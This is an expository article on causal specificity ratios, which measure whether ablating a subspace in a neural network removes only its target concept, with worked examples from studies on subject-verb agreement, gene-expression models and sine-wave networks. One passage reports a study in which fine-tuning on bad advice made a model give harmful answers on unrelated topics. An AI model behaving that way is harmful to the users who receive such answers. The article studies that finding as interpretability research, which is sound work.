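# Causal specificity ratios: measuring whether an ablation removes its target concept and nothing else

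## What ablating a concept means

A causal specificity ratio measures how precisely an intervention on a neural network hits its target. Researchers remove a part of the network's internal computation that they think carries a concept, a step called ablation. They then measure the harm to behaviour that depends on the concept and divide it by either the harm to behaviour that should have stayed the same or the harm from a comparable removal. The ratio belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, and has no standard definition or name. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) compares ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience, where a deficit after damage to a brain region suggests that the region helped produce the lost behaviour.

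Subject-verb agreement in English is a good example. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) illustrates it with "the cat leaps", which is correct, and "the cat leap", which is not. Similarly, a language model given "The dogs in the park" should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". Suppose a researcher removes "plural subject" from the model, and it now assigns a higher probability to "is". The model may have lost only the information that the subject is plural. But the removal could also have damaged the model so badly that it can no longer write English, and the wrong verb is just the one error the researcher tested for.

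### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In between, each layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, at each token position. This vector is called an activation. Pythia-70M is a small open model with six layers and 512 numbers per activation. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) examined its internals to find out how it handles agreement in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*.

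One of their prompts is "The man I saw yesterday", which makes five tokens. The model looks up a starting vector for each. Every layer then computes two contributions for each position. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier positions, while the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. The model adds both to the vector already there:

rₙ = rₙ₋₁ + attention output + MLP output

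where n counts the layers. This running vector, which every layer reads from and adds to, is the residual stream. After the last layer the model takes the dot product of the vector at the final position with a stored vector for each vocabulary token. The result is that token's score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For "is" to beat "are" after "yesterday", information about the number of "man" has to get from the second position to the fifth, and attention is the only route between positions.

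### Directions, subspaces and what it means to represent number

Usually no single entry of the activation stands for "plural". Solinsky and Pakhomov give the example of a neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 that responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. For the residual stream, there is a more basic reason not to look at single entries. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition*, applying an invertible linear transformation to all vectors of this kind and undoing it in the weights that read them gives an identical model with entirely different entries.

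Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a vector b of length one, and the activation h has the coordinate bᵀh along it. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it, an activation is approximately a sum,

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … ,

where ρⱼ(x) is the amount of property j in the input x and wⱼ is the direction for that property. A property of this kind is a feature. One direction may not be enough for a concept, so researchers often work with a subspace, the set of all vectors that some small group of directions can build. Its rank is the number of directions needed. An orthonormal basis describes it conveniently: k vectors of length one, all at right angles to each other.

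"The model represents number" can mean several things. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. At the lowest level, the activation contains information about the feature, meaning that some decoder can predict the feature better with the activation than without it. At a much higher level, changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. The lower claim does not imply the higher one, because a network can carry information that it never uses.

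An intervention can change a model's behavior through a direction that the model does not normally use for that behavior. Solinsky and Pakhomov found an example in Pythia using sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Switching on one direction at the last token of phrases like "The man that the dog sees" reliably made Pythia prefer plural verbs. In ordinary operation, though, the direction's value followed the grammatical number of the noun inside the clause ("dog"), not that of the main subject ("man"), so Pythia does not use it to make the verb agree with the main subject.

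The same study gives a reason to say that an ablation removes "plural" rather than "number". In Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, nearly all the noun-number features that affected the verb preference were high for plurals and low for singulars, as if singular were the default and plural were marked. On sentences with a relative clause, lowering Pythia's strongest such feature at the word-embedding stage to its singular value moved the verb preference 64% of the way from plural to singular. Raising the feature in singular sentences moved the preference only 21% of the way toward plural. Llama's dominant feature, however, had a larger effect when raised than when lowered.

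### The projection formula

Collect the k basis vectors of a subspace as the columns of a matrix P. Ablating the subspace by projection means replacing the activation as follows:

h → h − PPᵀh

Pᵀh gives the k coordinates of h inside the subspace, and multiplying by P turns them into a full-length vector, the part of h that lies in the subspace. Subtracting this vector from h leaves the rest. For example, if h = (2, 1, 3) and the subspace has the single direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), the coordinate is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, the part to remove is (1.2, 1.6, 0), and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6, 3). The remainder's coordinate along the direction is zero, so projecting a second time would change nothing.

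The formula deletes everything that those k coordinates held, whether or not it relates to grammatical number. If the coordinates also carried tense, or whether the noun names a person, the formula deletes that too. It also deletes any constant value they take on every sentence, so some researchers replace the coordinates with their average, or with their values from another input, instead of zero.

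Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, applied an adjustable version of the projection, h − αPPᵀh, to BERT, an older model that fills in masked words and has 768 numbers per activation. Setting α = 1 gives the projection itself, while α = 2 reverses the sign of the coordinates in the subspace, which should turn singular into plural. They found a rank-8 subspace by training linear classifiers, then changed the vectors at every position of layer 8 using α = 5. BERT's accuracy at choosing between "is" and "are" fell from 91.7% to 15.4%.

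The effect depended heavily on where the intervention was made. Changing only the subject's vector at layer 8 left accuracy at 57.5%. In a sentence like "The author that admires the teacher is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the author is singular, and by the middle layers BERT had spread this information over several positions. When the subject was the only cue, changing its vector alone in any layer up to the sixth brought accuracy close to zero. An ablation that "removed plural" therefore removed it only from certain layers and positions. An intervention's completeness is how fully it removes the concept, and an incomplete ablation can make a concept look unimportant when the model was still using it from somewhere else.

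### Interchange interventions

A researcher can also swap the coordinates instead of deleting them, which is called an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the model on a base input, such as "The dogs in the park", and on a source input, such as "The dog in the park", then reruns the base with part of its activation set to the value from the source. For a subspace, the new activation is h_base − PPᵀh_base + PPᵀh_source. If the subspace carries grammatical number, the model should now continue the sentence about several dogs as if there were one. Geiger and colleagues point out that an ablation can show that the model uses a concept but does not characterise how. An interchange lets the researcher make a sharper prediction, because they can specify which answer the model should switch to. Many papers call this operation activation patching, though Geiger and colleagues note that others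 use that phrase for ablations too.

### Measuring the effect

The simplest measure is accuracy. Hao and Linzen counted BERT as choosing the singular whenever it gave "is" a higher probability than "are". On this two-way choice, a fall from near 100% to 50% means the information about grammatical number is gone, and a fall to near zero means the intervention replaced it with the opposite number. Accuracy changes only when the preference flips, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one.

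Log-probability is a finer measure. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, and a loss of one nat divides a probability by e, about 2.7. It also works for behaviour that can't be judged from a single word. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) subtracted the log-probability of a harmless answer from that of a whole harmful answer of matched length, partly because the AI judge that scored free-form answers used only about ten distinct scores.

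The logit difference is one token's logit minus another's. Softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same total, so the difference equals the log of the ratio of the tokens' probabilities, such as ln(P("is")/P("are")). Solinsky and Pakhomov built their measure from such ratios over 367 verb pairs. They argue that a single pair is not enough because a feature that shifts "is" against "are" may relate to the progressive tense ("is going") rather than to number. They also give unlikely verbs less weight because rare verbs add noise. For example, after "The dogs that the cat sees", Pythia gives the wrong form "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the right form "shoot" 0.00005, an error of a third of a nat on words the model would hardly ever produce.

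KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the whole next-token distribution before the intervention, p, with the one after it, q. It is the sum over all tokens t of p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t)), and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

An invented example shows why the choice matters. Before ablation, a model that has read "The dogs in the park" gives "are" a probability of 0.30, "is" 0.03, and other sensible words a total of 0.67. One ablation swaps the probabilities of "are" and "is" and changes nothing else. Another also swaps their proportions but puts 99% of the probability on gibberish, leaving 0.0003 for "are", 0.003 for "is", and 0.0067 for the other sensible words, which keep their old proportions relative to one another.

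| Measure | Before | Only number lost | English lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred verb | are | is | is |
| Log-probability of "are" (nats) | −1.20 | −3.51 | −8.11 |
| Logit difference, "are" minus "is" | 2.30 | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| KL divergence from the original (nats) | 0 | 0.62 | 5.23 |

Accuracy and the logit difference do not distinguish the two. The log-probability of "are" is misleading because it makes the wrecked model look like the more successful ablation. KL divergence reflects the damage but does not separate it from the intended change. Solinsky and Pakhomov account for this by reducing their score whenever an intervention changes the total probability of a verb pair or of all non-verb words. This is sensible, but a single number does not show whether a low score comes from a weak effect or from side effects.

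### Superposition

Superposition is the main reason to doubt that we can find a subspace whose removal affects only the target concept. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles, and a network can use these with little interference as long as few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues showed this in small artificial networks. Given five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when it was trained on inputs where features were often active. When features were rarely active, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

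In the pentagon, removing one feature's direction reduces the plane to a line. The other four features survive on that line, the two neighbours at 95% of their former length and the two farther ones at 59%. But each neighbour now points the same way as one of the farther features, so later layers can't tell the two apart by direction alone. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write in *Spectral Superposition* that "modifying one inevitably perturbs others".

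In a larger space, ablating one feature still removes part of the others, but less of each. For d feature directions of length one in m dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of d(d − m)/m on the sum of the squared overlaps (squared cosines) between different features, counting each pair twice. That averages (d − m)/m per feature. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained some of their dictionaries for Pythia with 8,192 entries. If its 512-dimensional activations held that many features, ablating one feature's direction would remove all of that feature's squared length, which is 1, and on average at least 15 in total from the other features, or about 0.2% from each. Ablating a random direction would remove 16 on average, because the features' total squared length of 8,192 is spread over 512 dimensions. By this measure, ablating a feature's direction removes at least as much on average as ablating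 a random one, but it removes all of the target feature.

The geometry gives a reason to expect some damage from removing any subspace that features occupy, but it does not determine how much the output suffers. Most features are inactive on any given sentence, later layers can filter out small disturbances, and Shi and colleagues state explicitly that their bound does not directly limit the loss on a task. The damage therefore has to be measured to know whether it is trivial.

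Ivanov and colleagues distinguish features that share dimensions only to save room from features that share them because they are related. Better packing would not remove the second kind of overlap, which is probably common for grammatical number. One of Pythia's plural features is strongest on words for people ("men", "children") and another on concrete objects, so removing either may remove some meaning along with the grammar. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports the overlap described in its title, and ablation was one of its tests. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) ran ablations in GPT-2 for a range of grammatical phenomena. Only one phenomenon met all three of its criteria, and it was not subject-verb agreement. The paper concludes that the relevant information is "not cleanly separable from general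 sentence-level representations".

Hao and Linzen's result for BERT is more encouraging. They applied their number intervention to words other than nouns and verbs and found no effect on how well BERT predicted those words. The same intervention along a random subspace of rank 8 raised the average loss by almost 4 nats per word, which multiplied perplexity (the exponential of that loss) by 52.8. Since α was at least 2 throughout, these interventions pushed the component past zero and were harsher than simply removing it.

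In Nadaf's experiment, the ablation removed more than its target. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad advice can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Projecting a low-rank subspace out of the 5,120-dimensional residual stream throughout the fine-tuning cut such answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Projecting out a random subspace of the same rank changed nothing, so the choice of subspace mattered. But the successful projection also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

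Geiger and colleagues count the erasure of a concept as successful if it degrades the behaviour tied to that concept and changes no other behaviour. Hardly any ablation will meet that standard exactly when features overlap, so we need to measure how close each one comes. When the model that has lost "plural subject" writes "the dogs is", we can compare the damage to agreement with the damage to everything else the model could do, or with the damage that any ablation of the same size would have done.

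## How specificity ratios are defined

Geiger and colleagues put the ideal of a clean erasure in formal terms. The researcher first writes down what the model should do once the concept C is gone. This is a partial function A_C, which gives a degraded output for every input that depends on the concept and leaves all other inputs out. For "plural subject", A_C might assign "is" to "The dogs in the park" and leave out "Two plus two makes". A switch z, which is 0 normally and 1 after the erasure, then defines an idealised model:

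output(x, z) = A_C(x) if z = 1 and A_C covers x; otherwise, the original model's output on x.

The ablation succeeds if the real network behaves like this idealised model on every input, so even a change in the tenth decimal place of an unrelated probability is technically a failure. The theory also has a graded version, which averages the similarity of the two models' outputs over inputs. But this average depends heavily on the mix of inputs. If only 1% of them involve a plural subject, an ablation that does nothing still matches the idealised model on the other 99%.

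Specificity ratios avoid this by measuring the two kinds of change separately and dividing one by the other. They fall short of the ideal because they usually measure only how much damage the ablation did, whereas A_C specifies which wrong answer the model should give. If a model answered "The dogs in the park" with gibberish and every other prompt normally, it would fail the formal test but could still get an excellent ratio.

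### An older meaning of "causal specificity"

Philosophers of science used the phrase before interpretability researchers did, and they meant more than one thing by it. Woodward (2010), in *Causation in Biology*, distinguished two senses. In one, a cause is specific if many different settings of it lead to many different states of the effect. A radio's tuning dial is specific in this sense and its power switch is not. In the other, a cause is specific if it has only one kind of effect. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned the tuning-dial sense into a number, the mutual information between cause and effect when an experimenter sets the cause:

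specificity = I(Ĉ; E)

This is the number of bits that the setting of C provides about E. The hat on C means that the experimenter intervenes on C rather than only observing it.

The ratios in interpretability measure whether an intervention has only one kind of effect, and a cause can be specific in this sense without being specific in the other. An ablation, like a power switch, has only two settings, so it can carry at most one bit of information about its effect, however cleanly it works. Mutual information between a cause and one effect also stays the same if the cause has a hundred other effects, so it can't reveal the side effects that an interpretability researcher wants to detect. Interchange interventions are closer to the dial, because the researcher can copy in many different values and see whether the output follows.

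### Off-target ratios and null ratios

Write E(S, T) for the effect of ablating subspace S on task T, here the log-probability of the right answer that the model loses, in nats. Let O be a task that should not change, and let R be a comparison subspace of the same rank as S, which might be random, matched to S in some property, or found from scrambled labels. There are two main families of ratio:

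off-target ratio = E(S, T) / E(S, O)

null ratio = E(S, T) / E(R, T)

Suppose T is subject-verb agreement and O is choosing the right tense, as in "Yesterday the dogs" followed by "barked". In this invented example, ablating the chosen subspace raises the model's loss by 0.80 nats on agreement and 0.10 on tense. Ablating a random subspace of the same rank raises it by 0.08 on each. The off-target ratio is 0.80/0.10 = 8 and the null ratio is 0.80/0.08 = 10.

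The two numbers are close here, but they measure different things. The off-target ratio compares the effects of one intervention on different behaviours, while the null ratio compares the effects of different interventions on one behaviour. If ablating the chosen subspace had also worsened tense by 0.80 nats, the null ratio would still be 10, but the off-target ratio would fall to 1. We would expect this pattern from a hub, a part of the network that many computations pass through. If instead ablating the random subspace had worsened agreement by 0.80 nats and tense by 0.10, the null ratio would be 1. The off-target ratio of the chosen subspace would still be 8, but only because agreement is fragile and breaks under any ablation of that size.

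Nadaf's experiment on harmful answers shows how much a specificity score can depend on the choice of ratio. The ablation was as specific as possible by the null ratio, because ablating the random subspace had no effect. It would have scored poorly on an off-target ratio with the intended narrow behaviour in the denominator, because it eliminated that behaviour too.

A researcher can combine the two comparisons by first subtracting what a random ablation does:

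adjusted off-target ratio = [E(S, T) − E(R, T)] / [E(S, O) − E(R, O)]

In the example this is 0.72/0.02 = 36. The argument for subtracting is that any ablation of this rank would cause 0.08 of the 0.10 nats lost on tense, so only 0.02 is due to the chosen subspace. This assumes that generic and specific damage add together, which may not hold in a nonlinear network. The ratio is also very sensitive to small errors. If ablating the random subspace had lost 0.09 nats on tense, the ratio would be 72. At 0.10 it would be undefined, and at 0.11 it would be negative.

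The name a study gives its ratio doesn't show which of these definitions it uses. The work described below uses the terms "specificity ratio", "precision ratio" and "selectivity", with "selectivity" meaning a null ratio and "precision" meaning an off-target ratio. A statement that a subspace is "ten times more specific" is therefore incomplete without the numerator and the denominator.

*Criterion I3 — Specificity*, a page from a project on standards of evidence in interpretability, asks researchers to publish the target score, the control score and the ratio of the two. It accepts evidence from either an ablation of equal strength on an unrelated task or interchange interventions. In an interchange intervention, the researcher swaps the same subspace between sentences and measures how often the model's answer changes as predicted, first for the variable that the subspace should carry and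 then for a control variable. In the page's example, which uses subject-verb agreement, the target is the number of the subject and the control is the number of the object. Accuracies of 0.48 for subject number and 0.04 for object number would pass, with a ratio of 12. A control score near zero rules out only a hub that also carries object number, though the page claims that it rules out any hub. A subspace that carries both subject number and tense would also pass this test.

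### Differences, gaps and probe scores

The simplest alternative to a ratio is the difference, E(S, T) − E(S, O), which is 0.70 nats in the example. Unlike a ratio, it doesn't become extremely large when the off-target effect is close to zero. But it grows with the strength of the intervention. An ablation with effects of 0.08 nats on agreement and 0.01 on tense has the same off-target ratio as the example, 8, but a difference of only 0.07. One with effects of 1.60 and 0.90 has the same difference as the example, 0.70, but a ratio of only 1.8. Most people would not call this last ablation clean, so the difference alone can make an intervention look specific even when it has a large off-target effect.

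When a study has found a subspace for each of several concepts, it can use them as controls for each other. The own-versus-other gap is the average effect of the subspaces on their own concepts minus their average effect on the other concepts. Suppose the example also has a tense subspace, and ablating it has an effect of 0.50 nats on tense and 0.20 on agreement. The own effects average 0.65 and the other effects 0.15, so the gap is 0.50 nats. This design helps with fragile tasks, because if agreement broke under any ablation, ablating the tense subspace would have broken it too. Here, ablating the agreement subspace affects agreement four times as much as ablating the tense subspace does, even though the model uses both subspaces.

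| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Off-target ratio | 0.80 / 0.10 | 8 |
| Null ratio | 0.80 / 0.08 | 10 |
| Adjusted off-target ratio | (0.80 − 0.08) / (0.10 − 0.08) | 36 |
| Difference | 0.80 − 0.10 | 0.70 nats |
| Own-versus-other gap | (0.80 + 0.50)/2 − (0.10 + 0.20)/2 | 0.50 nats |

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included a gap of this kind in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders. In its targeted probe perturbation test, they train probes, which are simple classifiers that read a concept from the activations, for each of several classes, such as the professions in a set of short biographies. They pick the dictionary features that matter most to one probe, ablate them, and measure the accuracy of every probe on the altered activations. The score is the average fall in accuracy for the probe the features were chosen for, minus the average fall for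 the others. For example, if ablating the number features lowers the number probe's accuracy by 35 percentage points and the tense probe's by 4, and ablating the tense features lowers the tense probe's accuracy by 25 points and the number probe's by 6, the score is 30 − 5 = 25 points.

This score measures an ablation's effects on probes and does not include the model's output, which is an important limitation for causal questions. If the model never uses the information the probes detect, an ablation could score well without changing the model's behaviour.

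Some researchers prefer to score completeness and selectivity separately, each between 0 and 1, and report their harmonic mean. Unlike the plain ratios, the harmonic mean penalises an ablation that is highly selective because it hardly does anything.

### Off-target ratios in single-cell models

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, used an off-target ratio on networks that model gene expression. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers, each trained on measurements from about 30 million individual cells, with a cell equivalent to a text and its genes to the words. Kendiukhov trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of both models. To label each feature, he used biological databases to check which known functions were over-represented among the 20 genes on which the feature was most active.

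For the causal test in Geneformer, Kendiukhov chose 50 well-labelled features at layer 11, set them to zero one at a time in 200 cells, and let the remaining layers run. The ratio for a feature was

|average logit change at genes that match its label| / |average logit change at all other genes|.

The median specificity ratio over the 50 features was 2.36, and the mean was 8.98. Thirty features had ratios above 2, and six had ratios above 10. Dividing the average target effect over all features (−0.116) by the average off-target effect (−0.005) gives 23. The median, the mean and this ratio of averages all come from the same experiment, so a reader who saw only one would get a very different impression depending on which it was.

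A few extreme features pull the mean far above the median. The three highest ratios, 114.5, 108.1 and 55.7, make up about 62% of the sum behind the mean, which would be about 3.6 without them. The top-ranked feature, for the negative regulation of cell differentiation, changed its target logits by −0.208 and the others by +0.002. A feature for the mitotic spindle had by far the largest target effect of the ten most specific features, −2.799, but its off-target effect of −0.367 reduced its ratio to 7.6 and put it in eighth place. It would have come first if the features had been ranked by the difference between the two effects.

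A less obvious problem with the figure of 23 is that the averages keep their signs, so opposite changes cancel and inflate the ratio. The mitotic spindle feature alone contributes −0.007 to the off-target average of −0.005, so the other 49 features must on balance have pushed off-target logits up. If signs were ignored, the ratio of averages would be a weighted average of the individual ratios, in which features with large side effects count the most. Geneformer's highest ratios belong to features with tiny side effects, so the result would be fairly low. It could not exceed about 9, because the ten most specific features have target effects that add up to 4.71 and off-target effects that add up to 0.52, and every remaining feature has a ratio of 6.9 or less.

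The median is therefore the best guide to a typical feature, and it is modest. Some of it may still come from the set-up. Zeroing a feature directly changes the activation only at genes where the feature was active, and the labels come from the genes where it was most active, so some excess at the target genes is likely regardless of the biology. Positive and negative changes also cancel within each feature's averages, probably more over the many other genes than over the smaller target set, which makes the denominator too small. However, Kendiukhov also replaced the original activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which misses about 18% of the variance at this layer. Unless the baseline run uses the same reconstruction, this disturbs every gene and pulls the ratio toward 1.

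In scGPT the same test at layer 7 gave a median of 0.98 and a mean of 1.02, and none of the 50 features reached 2. Ablating a feature affected unrelated genes about as much as its own. Kendiukhov attributes this to the inputs. The original expression values were no longer available, so the experiment set them all to 1.0, which gave scGPT cells unlike any real one. This explanation is reasonable, but nobody has confirmed it by repeating the test with real values, so the comparison doesn't show that Geneformer's features are more specific than scGPT's.

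The paper also uses "specificity" to mean that the features responding to a gene's suppression match the genes it controls. Kendiukhov examined which features changed in cells where experimenters had suppressed a particular gene. At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 genes suppressed. Forty-eight of the genes code for proteins that control other genes, which are listed in a database, and the responding features matched that list in only three cases. Geneformer's features can have a fairly specific effect on the model's output and still carry little information about which genes control which.

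### Removing more and more features

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, used an off-target ratio to compare two kinds of sparse autoencoder. A standard autoencoder scores a feature by the inner product of the activation with the feature's direction, which equals the length of the activation times the cosine of the angle between them (for a direction of length one). Long activations therefore get high scores on many features. But the language model under study, Qwen3-8B, rescales the activation before each sublayer reads it, so most of the information about length is lost on the model. Naihin and Stambler replaced the score with

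‖x‖ᵃ · cos(x, w),

plus a scale and a bias, and let training choose the exponent a. At a = 1 this is the standard score and at a = 0 only the angle matters. Training settled at about 0.26 when all features shared one exponent, and at an average of about 0.08 when each had its own.

They then ablated the N features that a probe had identified as most relevant to a concept. They split the resulting logit change into an intended part, on the target class, and an unintended part. They call the quotient a precision ratio.

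| Features removed | 2 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard autoencoder | 5.6 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Cosine-scored autoencoder | 8.4 | 9.5 | 14.1 | 13.9 | 21.8 |

With two features removed, the two dictionaries look fairly similar. With 500 removed, the cosine-scored dictionary has a ratio more than 15 times as high as the standard one. Their intended effects are similar, 0.37 for the cosine-scored dictionary and 0.44 for the standard one, so nearly all of the gap comes from the unintended effects in the denominators, 0.017 and 0.30. The difference between intended and unintended effect is also a fair summary of these numbers, and by that measure the cosine-scored dictionary scores 0.35 and the standard one 0.14, a factor of about 2.5.

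The ratio rose because the intended effect grew faster than the unintended effect as more features were removed. In the cosine-scored dictionary, the unintended effect grew about 24-fold, from 0.0007 to 0.017, while the intended effect grew more than 60-fold, from only about 0.006. The ratio of 8.4 at two features therefore comes from an ablation that barely changed the target.

Naihin and Stambler attribute the standard dictionary's side effects to features that respond to activation length. Most of its features have no counterpart in the cosine-scored dictionary, and 86% of the activity of these unmatched features falls on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations. They argue that such features are mixed up with every concept. Their experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, which is that removing 500 features from the standard autoencoder may simply be a much bigger intervention,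 since its reconstructions on those same tokens are 9.5 times as long as the activations they should reproduce. The off-target ratio alone can't separate the two explanations, but ablating 500 random features of similar activity from each dictionary would help.

### A null ratio that has to fall to one

Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, report a null ratio, which they call "selectivity". A prior-data fitted network is a transformer trained on a huge number of synthetic datasets so that it can take the points of a new dataset as input and predict the missing values in a single pass. Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether these networks represent a wave's frequency when given points from that wave.

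They ran one network, with 128 numbers per activation, on 2,500 sine waves and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They ranked these directions by how strongly each correlated with frequency. Then they took two waves, A and B, and copied the top k coordinates from the run on B into the run on A. This is an interchange intervention, so the effect is a measure of transfer instead of damage:

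causal effect = 1 − MSE(patched prediction, prediction for B) / MSE(prediction for A, prediction for B)

where MSE is the mean squared error. A value of 0 means that the patched prediction is as far from B's as A's was, and 1 means that it has become B's. Selectivity is the causal effect of the top k directions divided by that of k random ones.

| Directions copied | Top-ranked | Random | Selectivity | Difference |
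|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.592 | 0.018 | 33.9 | 0.574 |
| 8 | 0.676 | 0.066 | 10.3 | 0.610 |
| 32 | 0.977 | 0.326 | 3.0 | 0.651 |
| 128 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.000 |

At full rank the null ratio must be 1, since any 128 independent directions span the whole space. As the rank rises toward 128, random subspaces capture more of the effect, so the ratio falls even though the chosen subspace also captures more. Two directions give the highest ratio but miss about 40% of the effect, while 32 directions transfer almost all of it with a ratio of 3. A null ratio of 34 from one study and 3 from another can't be compared without knowing the rank of each subspace and the dimension of the space containing it.

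The ratio also depends on how the effect is calculated. In experiments on real datasets, Sharma and colleagues used the distance between predictions without squaring it. A patch that covers half the distance to B scores 0.5 on this measure and 0.75 on the squared one. If a random patch covers a tenth of the distance, the null ratio is 5 using the unsquared distance and about 3.9 using the squared distance. In the middle of a larger network, the 64 directions of greatest variance (out of 192) had 2.7 to 15 times the effect of 64 random ones, measured by unsquared distance as a share of the effect of copying the entire activation.

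These results are good evidence that a few directions carry much of what the network uses, but weaker evidence that those directions carry only frequency. The causal effect compares whole predictions, and the sine waves also differed in phase, so a direction that carried phase could contribute to the score. Testing for that would have required an off-target measure, such as whether the prediction keeps A's phase when its frequency changes to B's.

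### A "specificity ratio" without an intervention

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, defines a specificity ratio that involves no ablation at all. Liu studied wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B to medical exam questions and sorted them into three kinds: factual errors, faulty logic, and "overthinking", in which the model usually gets the question right but goes wrong in a particular long answer. For each kind, Liu subtracted the average activation on wrong answers from the average on correct ones, which gives a direction v. The mean of the three directions is the shared direction v̄. The ratio is the share of v's squared length that lies outside the shared direction:

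specificity = ‖v − proj(v)‖² / ‖v‖² = 1 − cos²(v, v̄)

where proj(v) is the part of v along v̄. The failure directions averaged 0.119, so about 88% of each was common to all three. For comparison, Liu computed the ratio for the direction that separates harmful requests, which the model refuses, from harmless ones. It came to 0.999. Steering along this direction towards refusal made the model refuse more often, although steering the opposite way did not make it refuse less. By contrast, 29 attempts to correct overthinking by adding fixed directions produced no reliable improvement. Liu suggests the ratio as a possible check before trying to steer a model, while acknowledging that a comparison of two cases does not validate it.

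The comparison is also uneven because the failure directions are part of the average they are measured against, and the refusal direction isn't. Three unrelated failure directions, at right angles to one another, would score only 0.67. A random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.9998 against any fixed direction, so we would expect a score of 0.999 from almost any direction unrelated to medical errors. When Liu included refusal in the average, refusal's score fell to 0.851 and overthinking's rose to 0.335. The order stayed the same, but the gap was much smaller.

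More fundamentally, geometric specificity is independent of the four effects in the agreement example. If the direction for number had a cosine of 0.3 with some shared direction, its geometric specificity would be 0.91 whether or not the model used that direction to choose a verb.

Liu also ran an ablation. Projecting out the overthinking direction at layer 16 lowered exam accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while projecting out ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. The null ratio of these two changes would be −12, which has no sensible interpretation. Liu reports the difference of 3.9 points instead.

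## What the ratio assumes: the linear case worked out

The off-target ratio has a simple, exact formula if both behaviours depend linearly on the activation. Real networks aren't linear, but the formula shows what produces a high ratio and what a researcher assumes when reporting one.

Suppose the rest of the network computes the target behaviour, such as the logit difference between "are" and "is", as a linear readout g_Tᵀh, a weighted sum of the entries of the activation h. The off-target behaviour, such as the logit difference between "barked" and "bark", is another linear readout, g_Oᵀh. The weight vector g_T is the gradient of the target with respect to h, which is the direction in which a small change in h raises the target fastest. Suppose too that activations average to zero over the inputs, and let Σ be their covariance matrix.

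### Removing one direction

Projecting out a direction u of length one replaces h with h − u(uᵀh). A readout with weights g then changes by

−(gᵀu)(uᵀh).

The factor gᵀu is how strongly the readout uses the direction, and uᵀh is the input's coordinate along it. To get one number for all inputs, square the changes, average them and take the square root. This gives the root-mean-square (RMS) effect:

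RMS effect = |gᵀu| · √(uᵀΣu)

The square root is the standard deviation of the activations along u. It is the same for both behaviours, so it cancels:

off-target ratio = |g_Tᵀu| / |g_Oᵀu|

The ratio therefore does not measure how much the activations vary along u. If the activations along u are nearly constant across inputs, the ratio can be excellent even though removing u does almost nothing.

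The variance cancels only if the researcher measures both effects on the same inputs, which is often not the case. Agreement prompts and tense prompts are usually different sentences. If the coordinate along u is typically three times as large on the agreement prompts, the measured ratio is three times what the formula gives, even though the readouts haven't changed.

### A worked example

Suppose the activations have three independent coordinates with variances 100, 4 and 1. The target weights are g_T = (0, 1, 1) and the off-target weights are g_O = (1, 0.2, 0), so the target is the sum of the second and third coordinates, and the off-target behaviour depends almost entirely on the first.

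| Direction removed | Target effect | Off-target effect | Ratio | Target variance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First axis (top principal component) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Second axis | 2 | 0.4 | 5 | 20% |
| Third axis | 1 | 0 | infinite | 80% |
| Target gradient, g_T | 2.24 | 0.22 | 10 | 0% |
| Covariance-weighted gradient, Σg_T | 2.37 | 0.38 | 6.25 | 12% |

The target doesn't depend on the direction of greatest variance, so the top principal component scores 0. The third axis has the best possible ratio because the off-target behaviour doesn't depend on it, but removing it takes away only a fifth of the target's variance. A search for the highest ratio would select this axis and leave most of the concept in place. A ratio should therefore be reported with a minimum target effect.

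The covariance-weighted gradient, Σg_T = (0, 4, 1), gives each coordinate's covariance with the target. Neuroscientists use the same idea, called the Haufe transformation, to interpret decoders of brain activity. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a decoder may put weight on a source that carries no relevant signal, because doing so cancels noise the source shares with others. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix corrects for this.

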